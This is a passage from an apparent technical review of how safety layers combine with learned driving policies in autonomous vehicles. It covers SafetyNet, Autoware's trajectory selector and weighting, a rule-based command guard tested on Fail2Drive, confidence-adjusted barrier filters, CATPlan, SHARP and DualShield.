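A safety layer can make a car safer without helping engineers understand why the policy made a mistake. *AI Transparency* (Bagnell, 2024) gives the example of a truck that fails to move at a green light. With a single opaque network, engineers can only find more training data, retrain and hope that this fixes the fault. Aurora's system makes readable internal predictions, so engineers can check whether it missed the light, misread its colour, wrongly predicted that another driver would run a red light, or interpreted the scene correctly but made a bad decision. Torc, another self-driving truck company, calls the retraining of opaque models "whack-a-mole", because developers can't know whether new data has fixed the underlying fault. Torc's own system combines readable modules, trained together, with rule-based guardrails.

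The green-light example is especially hard for defenders of separation to answer because a stationary truck passes most safety checks. The all-time safety theorem doesn't guarantee sensible driving, so developers still have to find and fix faults that the safety layer never catches.

Bagnell also says that readable predictions let Aurora verify its system with "exponentially smaller quantities of data", though he gives no figures. The idea is that engineers can test whether the software recognises a red light without testing every combination of red lights and surrounding traffic. If a system makes four predictions and each has ten cases to test, testing them separately requires 40 cases instead of 10,000 combinations. The reduction is smaller when the predictions interact, such as when a lorry hides the light.

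Readable outputs are useful but can mislead. Bagnell concedes that when a system reports that it read the light as red, the report may offer little insight into *why* it did so, as with a person's report. In GM's design, the trajectory generator also receives the embeddings, so a correct decoded output doesn't prove that the trajectory depended on that output.

A driving model can be readable without a joined safety layer. PlusAI, for example, uses a readable driving model with independent guardrails. Some developers share the worry about opaque networks but favor a separate safety layer. Autoware's *Autonomous driving stack architecture*, a roadmap for open-source driving software, warns that single-network systems are hard to debug and validate. It proposes a "safety guardian" that compares the network's predictions with the output of dedicated safety perception, which can use lidar and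 radar. Version 2.0.0 of Autoware does not yet include this design.

### The cost of two systems

GM plans to base all its driving products, from basic driver assistance to driverless cars, on one general system. Agarwal expects data from any product to improve that system and, through it, the other products. A second complete system would need its own perception, planning, computing power and testing, and engineers would have to update it for each new sensor or vehicle.

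NVIDIA has taken on much of that burden. Its driving software for the Mercedes-Benz CLA runs an end-to-end system alongside a conventional safety system, a design the company defends as providing redundancy. Constellation Research's *A look at how Mercedes Benz, Nvidia collaborated on autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports NVIDIA chief executive Jensen Huang's estimate that the work with Mercedes took several thousand people and at least five years. The estimate covers the entire project, so we can't tell from it how much work the second system added.

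A small checker is much cheaper, but addressing the earlier complaints requires a bigger separate layer. It needs good perception to judge a swerve and a capable planner to find a way out of trouble. With both, it is close to a second driving system, and GM's objection to the cost is a serious one.

In *Autonomous-Vehicle Safety Demands True Redundancy* (2020), Mobileye argued that building two separate driving systems would make a car safer and get it on the road sooner. If each system has a one-in-10,000 chance of failing in a given hour, and the failures are independent, both will fail in the same hour about once in 100 million hours. Testers could then try to demonstrate the one-in-10,000 rate for each system, which takes far less driving than demonstrating the one-in-100-million rate for the whole car. A joined design saves the cost of duplication, but its developers can't use this calculation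 when a single perception error can defeat both the policy and the safety layer.

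## Choosing among candidate trajectories

The loosest way to join a learned policy to a safety layer is to have several planners propose trajectories, then check them and choose one in a common step. The planners need to share little more than a trajectory format, so a neural network and a rule-based planner can run in the same car without depending on each other's internals. Unlike a plain veto, this arrangement also gives the car another plan to follow when a check rejects the first. How much that helps depends on the other plans and the rule for choosing between them.

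### SafetyNet

An early system of this kind drove a car in downtown San Francisco. Vitelli, Chang and colleagues (2021), in *SafetyNet*, describe the work of Level 5, a self-driving division of Toyota's Woven Planet. Their network learned to drive by imitating 300 hours of human driving. It took in a list of nearby road users, a detailed map, the state of the traffic lights and the intended route, and it produced a trajectory. A light rule-based layer then ran three groups of checks:

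- Physical limits: the layer rejected trajectories with too much acceleration, too tight a curve, or too much jerk, which is the rate at which acceleration changes. The engineers found the limits by testing a real vehicle, then usually set stricter ones for comfort.
- Traffic law: a trajectory failed if it ran a stop sign or a red light, ignored another driver's right of way, or left the drivable surface.
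- Collisions: the layer compared the car's planned positions with the positions that a prediction module forecast for other road users. It also rejected trajectories that followed another vehicle too closely or left too little time before a collision.

If the trajectory passed, the car followed it unaltered. If not, the layer generated a set of substitutes aligned with the lane. Some held a steady speed, some kept a distance from the vehicle ahead, and some were emergency stops. The layer ran the same checks on these and chose the one closest to the rejected plan:

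$$\tau = \underset{\tau^i}{\operatorname{argmin}}\; \lVert \bar\tau - \tau^i \rVert_2$$

Here $\bar\tau$ is the network's trajectory and each $\tau^i$ is a substitute that passed the checks. The rejected plan still affects what the car does, because the formula selects the substitute closest to it. If the network plans to roll forward and both a gentle slowdown and an emergency stop pass, the car slows gently. A wider safety margin does not affect the choice among substitutes that passed.

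Vitelli and colleagues tested the system in simulation on 80 hours of recorded city driving, with these results per 1,000 miles:

| Event | Network alone | With the fallback layer | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 91.5 | 4.6 | −95% |
| Close calls | 74.5 | 45.0 | −40% |
| Uncomfortable braking | 312.8 | 24.2 | −92% |
| Passive driving | 213.9 | 277.0 | +30% |

"Collision" here includes coming within 5 cm of an object or the edge of the road. Adding the layer reduced the network's harsh braking in this case, which is useful evidence against the complaint that safety layers brake hard. It also increased passive driving, defined as falling behind the human driver in the recording while travelling at least 5 m/s slower. Vitelli and colleagues attribute the increase to the layer's caution. The substitute trajectories may also have contributed, since one that follows the lane can stop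 the car behind a parked van but can't take it around.

Collisions stayed close to zero with the layer on, even when the network had trained on very little data. The all-time safety theorem predicts this for a sound layer, but SafetyNet's layer did not meet the theorem's conditions. A valid monitor has to allow for everything other road users might do within the assumed limits, and SafetyNet checked the trajectory against only one forecast of their movements. In one simulated failure, that forecast was wrong. The layer approved a trajectory that took the car close to the dividing line, an oncoming vehicle suddenly changed speed, and no substitute trajectory could restore a comfortable gap.

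The road test covered a little over 150 miles with safety drivers aboard. At the simulated collision rate, the complete system would have had less than one collision in that distance, so the test was too short to confirm the rate. The fallback layer took over from the network for about 7.9% of the driving time. Some of that time probably involved plans that were uncomfortable but not unsafe, since the physical limits were stricter than safety required.

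### Handing over to a second planner

SafetyNet's layer had a short menu of manoeuvres. The dual-process planner that Janssen and colleagues tested in October 2026 can search for a new path instead. Its learned half, a published network called TransFuser++, turns a camera image and laser scans into a target speed and a path. The system then works through these steps:

1. It simulates how the car would follow the path over the next three seconds at most, and where other road users would be if they kept their present speed and steering.
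2. It reads off the risk at each point of that motion from its risk map, where every road user is a hill. The hill for a car peaks at 2 if the car is behind and at 4 if a collision could be less than two seconds away.
3. It takes the highest total along the trajectory. If that exceeds 0.7, the network loses control.
4. A conventional planner takes over, using model predictive control. This method searches for the best sequence of steering and acceleration over the next few seconds, carries out the beginning of it, and searches again from the car's new position.

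The check uses the highest value, so one dangerous moment is enough to reject a path, however safe the rest of it is. Janssen and colleagues deliberately left comfort and progress out of the check so that slow driving alone never takes control away from the network. The conventional planner uses the same risk map to find its path, so the two work to the same standard, but an error in the map affects both.

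The 89% fall in collisions comes from 160 simulated encounters in which a car or an ambulance ran a red light at 35 to 55 km/h. The network alone hit the other vehicle in 48 encounters, and the combined system hit it in five. The simulator supplied some of the checker's information. The network alone never ran into trees or fences, but the combined system did in seven encounters, all at one intersection. In these, the conventional planner steered away from the other vehicle but planned a sharper turn than the car could make. Including these seven crashes, the total fell from 48 to 12, a 75% reduction.

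Janssen and colleagues also tested a newer network, TFv6, without a checker. The car hit the other vehicle eight times and hit nothing else. In these scenarios, replacing the network worked about as well as adding a checker to the old one. They did not test TFv6 with the checker, so it is unknown whether the checker would have prevented those eight collisions or caused new ones with fences.

The system would also need work before it could run in a car. The checks and the search took so long that the simulation ran slower than real time. The network's path reaches only 12.5 m ahead, and the system shortens its three-second simulation to fit. At 15 m/s, the fastest speed the conventional planner allows, the car covers that distance in 0.8 seconds and needs about 14 m to stop, even braking at 8 m/s². A danger just beyond the end of the path could go unnoticed until the car was too close to stop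 for it.

### Autoware's selector

SafetyNet and the dual-process planner always start with the network's plan and try a rule-based one only if that fails. Autoware, the open-source driving software, has a design that can choose among proposals from several planners. Autoware Foundation's *Detailed architectural interface* calls any software that proposes trajectories a generator. A generator could be a traditional rule-based planner, a network that goes straight from sensor data to a path, or a company's proprietary model. Several generators can run in parallel, and a selector then checks and ranks their trajectories regardless of how each was produced.

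The idea came from problems with Autoware's older planner, which split driving decisions among many modules. *The difficulty in handling complex scenarios due to the hierarchical architecture*, a discussion among Autoware's developers, explains that modules meant to work independently had to coordinate more closely as traffic situations grew complicated, which made them difficult to change. In the new design, a developer can add a whole planner without changing the rest.

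The selector processes the proposals in four steps.

1. **Merging.** The selector keeps only the newest set of trajectories from each generator and discards any older than 0.2 seconds, according to Autoware Foundation's *Trajectory Concatenator*. It combines the rest into one list ten times a second. The age limit matters because a car at 15 m/s travels 3 m in 0.2 seconds, so an old trajectory starts from a place the car has already left.
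2. **The safety gate.** Built-in checks cover the vehicle's physical limits, map boundaries the car may not cross, traffic lights and crosswalks. The gate deletes a trajectory that fails. An earlier version, which Autoware Foundation's *Trajectory safety filter* documents, looked three seconds ahead and by default required at least two seconds before any collision.
3. **Ranking.** Each surviving trajectory gets a score based on its level of safety risk and its source, meaning the learned planner or a backup. Developers can add measures of driving quality.
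4. **Conversion.** The selector takes the trajectory with the highest score and puts it into the form that the car's controller expects.

Like GM's guardrails, the gate checks finished trajectories, but the ones it checks can come from unrelated planners. One of Autoware's generators is a minimal rule-based planner that follows the centre of the lane, so the car may still have a trajectory to follow if the gate rejects all those from the network.

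However, the backup must also pass the gate, and it may fail. Autoware Foundation's *Trajectory Adapter* specifies that if no candidate remains, the last step sends out an empty list. Some other part of the car must then stop it. The all-time safety theorem requires the layer to always produce an action that passes, and adding generators alone can't ensure that. Missing data is another weak point. In the June 2026 version described in Autoware Foundation's *Trajectory Selector*, the selector produces no output if it lacks the map, the list of other road users, or data on the car's own motion, but it continues without traffic-light data.

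For now, the design is mostly a plan. The Autoware Foundation released Autoware 2.0 on November 2, 2026 (*Newsroom*, 2026). Version 2.0.0 includes the selector's software but does not launch it, and the Foundation's *Architecture 2.0* still listed that status in late November. The user picks one planner at start-up, either the default rule-based planner or the learned Diffusion Planner. By default, the Diffusion Planner produces only one trajectory per cycle, so there is nothing to rank.

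Version 2.0.0 checks that trajectory with a simpler component. Autoware Foundation's *Planning Validator* lists three responses to an invalid trajectory: send it to the controller anyway, send nothing, or repeat the last valid one. The user chooses one in advance, and none of them generates a new plan for the current situation.

### How the weights decide

Once a gate has removed the dangerous trajectories, the ranking determines what the car does whenever more than one remains. One of Autoware's developers nonetheless described ranking as a minor matter in the same discussion, comparing it to the choice of a driving style, such as whether to change lanes assertively or stay put.

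Autoware Foundation's *autoware_trajectory_ranker* evaluates each trajectory at 16 points, half a second apart. Its measures include distance travelled, time to collision, sideways acceleration and jerk. The ranker multiplies each measure by a weight, gives earlier points more influence than later ones, and adds up the results.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows how the weights affect the choice. A delivery van has stopped half in the lane, and three trajectories have passed the gate. Each has separate scores from 0 to 1 for progress, safety margin and comfort.

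| Trajectory | Source | Progress | Margin | Comfort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: pass the van at speed | Learned planner | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| B: slow down, then pass | Rule-based planner | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| C: stop behind the van | Backup planner | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.9 |

The total is the sum of the three scores, each multiplied by its weight. If comfort always has a weight of 0.2, progress and margin share the remaining 0.8, and the winner depends on how they share it:

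| Progress weight | Margin weight | Total for A | Total for B | Total for C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.2 | **0.80** | 0.72 | 0.44 | A |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.68 | **0.72** | 0.62 | B |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.56 | 0.72 | **0.80** | C |

The road, the van and the three plans are the same in every row. The car follows plan B only when the progress weight is between about 0.29 and 0.47. If an engineer raises the weight from 0.4 to 0.5, perhaps because passengers complain of slow rides, the car passes the van at speed.

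A preference for one source can also change which trajectory wins. With progress and margin each weighted 0.4, B scores 0.04 higher than A, but a bonus of 0.05 for the learned planner's trajectories puts A ahead. A bonus for the backup planner would instead make the car stop more often. When scores are this close, the winner can also change from one cycle to the next, and the car may switch repeatedly between planners.

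The relative weight of near and later steps also needs care. If each half-second step counts 0.8 times as much as the one before, a hazard five seconds ahead has about a tenth of the weight of an immediate one. Some discounting is reasonable because forecasts become less reliable further ahead, but a heavy discount favours plans that start well and lead to problems later.

Weights cannot safely replace the gate. Suppose A would actually clip the van, so that its margin score is zero, and the designers have set the weights at 0.7 for progress, 0.1 for margin and 0.2 for comfort. A still scores 0.82, against 0.72 for B, and the car chooses the crash. NAVSIM, a benchmark for driving networks, avoids this by multiplying instead of adding where safety is concerned. In simplified notation, the formula that *SafeDrive* (2026) sets out is

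$$\text{score} = s_{\text{collision}} \times s_{\text{road}} \times \frac{\sum_m w_m s_m}{\sum_m w_m}$$

The first two terms penalise collisions and leaving the drivable area. A violation can reduce its term to zero, which makes the whole score zero regardless of the weighted average of progress, time to collision and comfort. Autoware's gate serves the same purpose by removing the trajectory before ranking starts.

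The weights affect safety even with a gate. A gate that requires at least two seconds to collision accepts a trajectory with 2.1 seconds as readily as one with 10. The weights used to rank the accepted trajectories then determine whether the car routinely drives near the limit, where a small perception error matters most. A safety argument for the selector therefore has to justify the weights as well as the gate's checks.

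### NVIDIA's two stacks

NVIDIA uses the competing arrangement in a commercial product, the DRIVE AV software in the Mercedes-Benz CLA. DRIVE AV contains two complete sets of driving software, which NVIDIA calls stacks. One is a conventional "safety-certified perception and planning stack", and the other is an end-to-end stack that uses the Alpamayo driving model.

At an industry conference in Japan in September 2026, NVIDIA product director Matt Cragun said that the classical stack and the reasoning stack each generate a trajectory, and that an arbitration layer evaluates the two in real time and selects one (reported in 日経ビジネス電子版 Special, *E2E自動運転サミット2026 イベントリポート AI技術の開発から社会実装 サプライチェーンの変化まで*, 2026). The largest Alpamayo model has 34 billion parameters, so NVIDIA compresses it to about 2 billion for use in the car.

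Similar combinations are now common. At the same conference, Fujita of PwC Consulting said that most developers combine rules that handle the safety constraints with end-to-end AI that judges the situation. NVIDIA goes further by giving its classical stack its own perception as well as planning. That stack might detect a pedestrian that the reasoning stack misses, and plan to stop, whereas SafetyNet's network and fallback layer shared one perception system.

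Whether the car then stops depends on the arbitration layer. If it checks both trajectories against an object list that includes the pedestrian, it can reject the plan to drive on. If its list comes from the reasoning stack, which missed the pedestrian, both trajectories look safe and stopping looks like needless delay. Any weight on progress would then favor driving on. NVIDIA's descriptions of DRIVE AV don't specify which perception data the arbitration layer uses, how it scores a trajectory, or how often it chooses each stack. Those details determine how much protection the second stack adds.

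## Correcting the policy's commands with shared information

A safety layer with a correcting rule changes the policy's command only as much as safety requires, for instance by easing off the throttle, whereas a selector either accepts a plan or replaces it with another. To correct commands well, the layer needs information about the car's surroundings and the policy's planned path. The policy has already computed both, so several recent designs feed its detections, its path or a measure of its confidence into the layer. Others send information from the layer to the planner, so that the planner takes likely interventions into account.

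### A guard on the final command

The fullest example is the rule-based guard that Patiño Idarraga and colleagues released in August 2026. It sits between a trained driving network and the car's throttle, brake and steering. The guard has no learned parts and leaves the network unchanged. The network is TransFuser v6 (TFv6), which Janssen and colleagues ran without a checker in their red-light tests. Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues trained TFv6 to imitate an expert driving program (*LEAD*, 2026), and it scored 95 out of 100 on Bench2Drive, a widely used simulated driving test.

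When the network computes a command, it also produces a description of the scene. The guard uses four signals from that same pass:

- detected objects, each with a position, a type and a confidence score
- a labelled map of the surroundings, seen from above
- radar returns, which give an object's distance and how fast it is approaching or receding
- the waypoints of the path the network has planned

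Each signal provides information the others lack. A detection gives an object's type, and radar gives its speed.

Five rules then turn these signals into limits on the command.

| Rule | When it acts | What it limits |
|---|---|---|
| Collision | A solid object lies on the planned path | Throttle and brake |
| Speed limit | The car exceeds the urban limit | Throttle and brake |
| Red light | The car is running out of room to stop at the line | Throttle and brake |
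| Pedestrian | Someone is in the crossing area ahead, or about to enter it | Throttle and brake |
| Steering stability | The car is turning too sharply for its speed | Steering |

The collision rule is the most elaborate and works in four steps:

1. It joins the waypoints into a line that starts at the car.
2. It ignores every object outside the corridor around that line, which narrows when the path swings around an obstacle.
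3. It searches the corridor in two ways. One starts from the camera's detections and adds radar speeds. The other uses radar alone and responds to anything solid, whatever it is. Radar also picks up a lot of roadside clutter, but the corridor filters most of it out. The guard acts on the more cautious of the two results.
4. It compares the gap to the object with a safe distance and converts the result into a limit on throttle and brake.

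For an object moving in the car's direction, the safe distance is the gap from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, without the allowance for acceleration during the response time. For an oncoming vehicle, the rule applies the stopping formula to the closing speed. The car in the earlier example, travelling at 10 m/s, needed 11.3 m to stop for a stationary van, but it needs 39.3 m if the other vehicle is approaching at the same speed.

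The rule also blocks the throttle whenever something on the path is not clearly pulling away. If a confirmed obstacle briefly vanishes from the detections, the guard keeps treating it as present for a short time.

### One correction in numbers

The guard describes a command with two numbers. The first, *u*, runs from −1 (full brake) to 1 (full throttle), and the second, *s*, is the steering, also between −1 and 1. The red-light rule begins by finding the highest speed from which the car could still stop at the line:

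$$v_{\text{stop}} = \sqrt{2\,a\,d}$$

Here *a* is the braking the designers assume and *d* is the distance to the line, minus a buffer. The rule then limits *u* according to how the car's speed *v* compares with that safe speed:

$$u \le \frac{v_{\text{stop}} - v}{v_c}$$

The constant $v_c$ determines how strongly the rule reacts, and the guard keeps the limit between −1 and 1.

As an invented example, suppose a car enters a turn at 10 m/s as the light goes red, 9 m from the line after subtracting the buffer. If the designers assume braking of 4.5 m/s², the safe speed is 9 m/s. With $v_c$ set at 2.5 m/s, the limit on *u* is (9 − 10)/2.5 = −0.4, so the car must apply at least 40% of its braking. At 10 m/s, the steering rule allows *s* to reach 0.12, which corresponds to a sideways acceleration of 3 m/s² in an ordinary-sized car.

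The network proposes half throttle and a sharp turn: *u* = 0.5 and *s* = 0.20. The guard looks for the allowed command with the smallest squared distance from that proposal:

$$\min_{u,\,s}\;(u - 0.5)^2 + (s - 0.20)^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad u \le -0.4,\;\; s \le 0.12$$

The answer is *u* = −0.4 and *s* = 0.12, at a squared distance of about 0.82. Full braking with the wheels straight would also satisfy the rules, but its squared distance is 2.29. The car therefore brakes at 40% and turns a little less sharply. Mathematicians call this operation a projection. It moves a point outside the permitted region to the nearest point inside it.

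Each rule limits only one of the two numbers, so this projection trims each number to its limit. It always has a solution because the four rules on throttle and brake all set upper limits, the lowest of which applies, and full braking satisfies them all. The drawback is that the guard can only slow the car or reduce its steering, so it can't accelerate out of danger or swerve around an obstacle.

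Patiño Idarraga and colleagues describe the corrections as safe by construction, provided perception of the hazard is correct. The red-light formula also depends on the length of the buffer. When the car is travelling at exactly the safe speed, the limit on *u* is zero, which rules out throttle but does not require braking. However, the car would need to start braking at 4.5 m/s² immediately to stop at the line. The guard brakes hard only once the car has exceeded the safe speed, so the buffer must be long enough to make up for the late braking.

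### The Fail2Drive test

*Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) presents a closed-loop test of how driving networks handle situations missing from their training. It runs in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, and has 200 short routes, averaging 219 m, arranged in 100 pairs. Both routes in a pair have the same location and traffic. One contains a type of hazard included in training, and the other changes the hazard's appearance, layout or behaviour. For example, animals may cross instead of pedestrians, hay bales may block the road, or a wall across the lane may carry a photograph of an open road.

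The seven learned models' success rates fell by an average of 22.8% on the changed routes. A rule-based planner that received exact object positions from the simulator still succeeded on 95.3% of those routes, so they are drivable.

A guard using the network's own perception could prevent some of the failures. On a blocked road, TransFuser++, an earlier relative of TFv6, detected the vehicle in its way but still planned to continue at full speed. PlanT 2.0, a learned planner that gets exact positions from the simulator, lost 69.5% of its combined score when the road was fully blocked. Both had the information they needed, and a simple rule applied to it would have commanded braking.

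Other failures began earlier, in object detection. TransFuser++ drove into large obstacles that its detector had not reported, although they were plainly visible in its laser scans. A rule relying on those detections would also have missed the obstacles, which is a good reason for the guard to have a search that uses only radar.

Patiño Idarraga and colleagues ran TFv6 with the guard three times on each of the 200 routes, using a different random seed each time. The driving score rises with progress along the route and falls with infractions. The success rate is the share of runs that finish cleanly.

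| | Familiar scenes, no guard | Familiar scenes, with guard | Unfamiliar scenes, no guard | Unfamiliar scenes, with guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving score | 90.2 | 86.7 | 79.5 | 80.0 |
| Success rate | 93.3% | 92.3% | 70.7% | 81.3% |

On unfamiliar scenes, collisions with pedestrians fell from 6.3% of routes to 3.0%, collisions with fixed objects from 15.0% to 7.7%, and collisions with vehicles from 4.7% to 3.3%. These percentages come from 300 runs, so pedestrian collisions fell from 19 runs to nine, and vehicle collisions from 14 to ten. The drop in vehicle collisions could easily be chance.

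The guard achieved this by slowing the car. The share of routes with a minimum-speed infraction, the simulator's penalty for driving too slowly, rose from 72.3% to 92.0%, and timeouts rose by five to eight percentage points. The success rate evidently does not count slow driving as a failure, since 81.3% of runs succeeded even though 92.0% had this infraction. The driving score penalises lost progress, which helps explain why it barely changed.

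Patiño Idarraga and colleagues blame the metric, because a car that waits for a gap can score lower than one that drives further and then crashes. They are right that a crash and a delay shouldn't count the same, but delay still matters to passengers and to the traffic behind. A metric that ignores delay makes any layer that can only slow the car look better than it is.

The guard most clearly hurts performance where the network already drives well. On Bench2Drive, it reduced the driving score from 94.5 to 89 and the success rate from 99.0% to 94.8%. The network had little room to improve on these routes, so most of the guard's interventions were probably unnecessary.

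The unguarded scores in the table come from the benchmark's public leaderboard, and the guarded ones come from the guard's developers. Both used the same released network, but results can vary from run to run, and the paper doesn't report by how much. The half-point rise in driving score on unfamiliar scenes is therefore weak evidence of improvement. Run-to-run variation is less likely to explain the gain of more than ten points in success rate. That gain is also larger than the one from switching to BridgeDrive, which had the highest success rate of the unguarded learned models in the comparison, at 75.0%. In the red-light tests, by contrast, replacing the network helped about as much as adding a checker.

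All of this happened in simulation. Gerstenecker and colleagues do not expect results from CARLA to transfer directly to real roads, and they regard success in CARLA as necessary but not sufficient.

### Letting confidence set the strictness

The safety layer keeps the same margins whether or not the policy is driving in familiar conditions. A wide margin slows a policy that is driving well, while a narrow one leaves little room to correct the policy's mistakes. In a racing experiment published in October 2026, Borquez and Fisac tested a filter that adjusts the margin to the policy's confidence as the car drives.

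Their filter gives each state a margin *h*. It considers three emergency stops: one with the wheels straight, one with full left steering and one with full right. The margin is the clearance the car would keep from the edge of the track during the best of the three. At every step, the filter chooses the command closest to the policy's that meets this condition:

$$h_{t+1} - h_t \ge -\gamma\, h_t$$

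Engineers call this a barrier condition. The number γ, between 0 and 1, is the largest fraction of the current margin that the car may use up in one step. Suppose the margin is 1 m and the policy heads straight for the edge. After five steps, at least 0.66 m remains if γ is 0.08, but as little as 0.02 m may remain if γ is 0.55. Neither setting lets the margin fall below zero as long as the filter's model of the car is right, so both are safe within the operational design domain, though the filter intervenes earlier with the smaller γ.

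The confidence score comes from an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then tries to reconstruct it. Borquez and Fisac trained one on the policy's laser scans. It reconstructs unfamiliar scenes less accurately than familiar ones, so a large error means low confidence. The filter sets γ to 0.55 at full confidence and lowers it to as little as 0.08 as confidence falls.

They compared this with two fixed settings over 60 laps each, first on a track with the grip the filter assumed and then on a slippery track with the filter still set for normal grip.

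| Filter | Laps finished, normal grip | Average lap | Laps finished, slippery track | Average lap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 23.6 s | 0 | – |
| Fixed, permissive (γ = 0.55) | 60 | 30.4 s | 48 | 31.9 s |
| Fixed, strict (γ = 0.08) | 60 | 31.4 s | 60 | 31.3 s |
| Set by confidence | 60 | 30.2 s | 60 | 30.8 s |

On normal track, the adjustable filter was about as fast as the permissive one. On slippery track, the adjustable and strict filters both finished every lap, and the adjustable one was half a second faster. The permissive filter crashed in ten laps there and ran out of time in two.

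These gains are modest. The car never crashed with the strict filter either, and that filter slowed it by at most 1.2 seconds a lap. As Borquez and Fisac point out, the safety result on the slippery track also depended on a coincidence. The autoencoder can't detect grip. Its confidence fell at sharp corners because the policy had not trained on them, and these happened to be where low grip made the filter's model wrong. On an icy stretch of a familiar road, confidence could stay high, leaving the filter too permissive.

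### Predicting collisions from the planner's internal features

The autoencoder evaluates only the policy's input, not how the policy responds to it. *CATPlan* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) instead uses features from inside the driving network to estimate whether the network's current plan will end in a collision.

CATPlan is a small network added to two end-to-end driving models, UniAD and VAD. Just before either model outputs its plan, it holds a list of numbers that encodes the plan and other lists that encode the likely movements of each detected road user. CATPlan takes in these lists, relates the plan to each road user, and outputs a probability of collision. Training CATPlan doesn't change the driving model. Its training labels come from a penalty that developers already use when training these driving models, which applies when a planned path comes too close to the recorded positions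 of other road users.

In simulated near-crashes, CATPlan scored 70.6% at telling plans that led to collisions from plans that did not, where 50% is chance and 100% is perfect. A simpler method, which compares the planned path with the model's own predictions of where others will go, scored 49.4%. The model's internal features evidently contain useful information that its final predictions lose.

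CATPlan is still too unreliable to control the brakes alone. On real driving recordings, it did best with VAD, for which about 62 in every 1,000 plans counted as collisions. With the alarm set to catch half of them, 45.6% of its alarms were correct. That works out to about 31 correct alarms, 37 false alarms and 31 missed collisions per 1,000 plans. Plans that merely pass too close to something also count as collisions, so a correct alarm does not necessarily mean that a crash was coming.

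Two of the simulated cases show that such a monitor can catch a bad plan but can miss a hazard the policy hasn't detected. In one, UniAD detected a car approaching from the side but still planned to drive straight on, and CATPlan correctly predicted the collision. In the other, UniAD failed to detect a bus directly ahead, so it produced no features for the bus, and CATPlan raised no alarm.

CATPlan also has trouble with unfamiliar scenes. Xiong and colleagues found that it was nearly perfect when its training and test data came from the same recorded drives, even if the type of hazard differed, but much weaker on new drives. A learned monitor can therefore fail in the same conditions as the policy it monitors. The guard's fixed rules don't have this weakness, but the perception that supplies their inputs does.

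### Planners that anticipate the safety layer

Information can also flow from the layer to the planner. A planner that ignores the layer may repeatedly choose manoeuvres that look efficient but end in emergency braking. *SHARP* (Hu, Nakamura and Fisac, 2021) addresses this with a planner that includes the layer in its forecasts. If the layer would reject an action at some future step, the planner substitutes the fallback's action at that step and scores the plan with the emergency manoeuvre included.

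Suppose a car is deciding whether to overtake, using invented penalties for time and effort. Overtaking has a penalty of 10 if the other driver stays in lane, but there is a 20% chance that the driver drifts across and triggers an emergency manoeuvre with a penalty of 60. Waiting has a penalty of 15. A planner that ignores the safety layer compares 10 with 15 and overtakes. A planner that accounts for the layer calculates an average penalty of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 60 = 20 for overtaking, so it waits. If the chance of drifting were only 5%, the average would be 12.5 and this planner would overtake.

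SHARP estimates these chances by starting from a few likely intentions for the other driver, such as preferring the left or right lane, and updating their probabilities as the driver moves. If the driver behaves unpredictably, SHARP relies less on its forecast. It then plans over a tree of up to 70 possible future states, which took an average of 60 milliseconds on a laptop.

Hu and colleagues tested SHARP in simulated overtaking and at a simulated intersection, using 50 recorded human trajectories from Waymo's public dataset in each scenario. Every planner they compared used the same safety layer. On average, SHARP reduced the driving cost by at least 16% compared with a similar planner that took no account of the layer. Because SHARP leaves the layer unchanged, the all-time safety theorem still applies, and a wrong forecast makes the driving less efficient but not less safe.

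SHARP's forecasts assume that other drivers don't react to the car, which makes the planner too cautious in situations that people settle by negotiation. *Active Uncertainty Reduction for Safe and Efficient Interaction Planning* (Hu, Isele and colleagues, 2023) removes that assumption. Its planner can edge toward a gap to find out whether the other driver will make room, but it still penalizes emergency interventions. In one comparison, a planner that anticipated the safety layer but didn't probe the other driver's intentions never overtook. A planner that probed without anticipating the layer caused near misses and emergency interventions, while one that did both overtook efficiently.

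Over 50 simulated overtakes, the combined planner had no collisions, and its driving cost was 19% lower than that of a planner tuned to avoid collisions without a safety layer. The 19% therefore reflects the benefit of adding a layer as well as the benefit of anticipating it. The team also ran the system on one-tenth-scale cars.

*DualShield* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses one safety calculation in both the planner and the safety layer. For each combination of positions, headings and speeds, it computes in advance how close another vehicle could get in the next second if that vehicle's driver did the worst possible thing and the car responded as well as it could. The planner penalises paths that enter states from which the car might be unable to avoid a collision. The layer uses the same precomputed values in a barrier condition and makes the smallest correction to the command that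 satisfies it. If no available command satisfies the condition, the layer keeps the violation as small as possible.

In simulation, DualShield made U-turns across the path of two vehicles, whose drivers might yield, ignore the car or speed up to block it. It completed all 100 turns without a collision, in 4.7 seconds on average. A similar planner that had no safety layer and only penalised getting too close took 4.3 seconds but crashed in 10% of trials. DualGuard-MPPI had no crashes but completed only 80% of the turns and took 7.39 seconds. Since DualGuard-MPPI also uses the safety scores in both its planner and its safety layer, DualShield's advantage over it probably comes from a better method of searching for paths.

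None of these planners is a learned driving policy. SHARP and its successor find their plans by optimisation. DualShield borrows its search method from diffusion models, neural networks that generate images by gradually removing noise, but it computes each step from equations rather than with a trained network. These planners can account for the safety layer because they compare many possible futures before acting, which takes time. DualShield needs 0.78 seconds to produce each plan, but its simulated car needs a new command every 0.1 seconds.

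## Teaching the policy the safety rules, and whether a layer is still needed

A neural network can learn during training which plans break the safety rules and stop proposing them. This training can do much of the work that SHARP and DualShield do while the car drives. The better the network learns, the less often a safety layer has to step in, and some developers would rather rely on the trained network alone.

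### Penalties for unsafe plans

The simplest method adds a penalty to the training loss, the number that training minimizes. For a network that imitates human drivers, the loss usually measures how far its planned path lies from the path a human drove. That distance is a poor measure of safety, because an error of half a metre may be harmless on a wide road but make the car hit a cyclist on a narrow one.

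Sural and Rajkumar (2026), in *DriveSafer*, add three penalties to an existing end-to-end model called DiffusionDrive. One applies when the path leaves the drivable area, one when the motion is jerky, and one when the car comes too close to another road user. For each road user at each moment, the third penalty is

$$\max(0,\; d_{\text{col}} - d)$$

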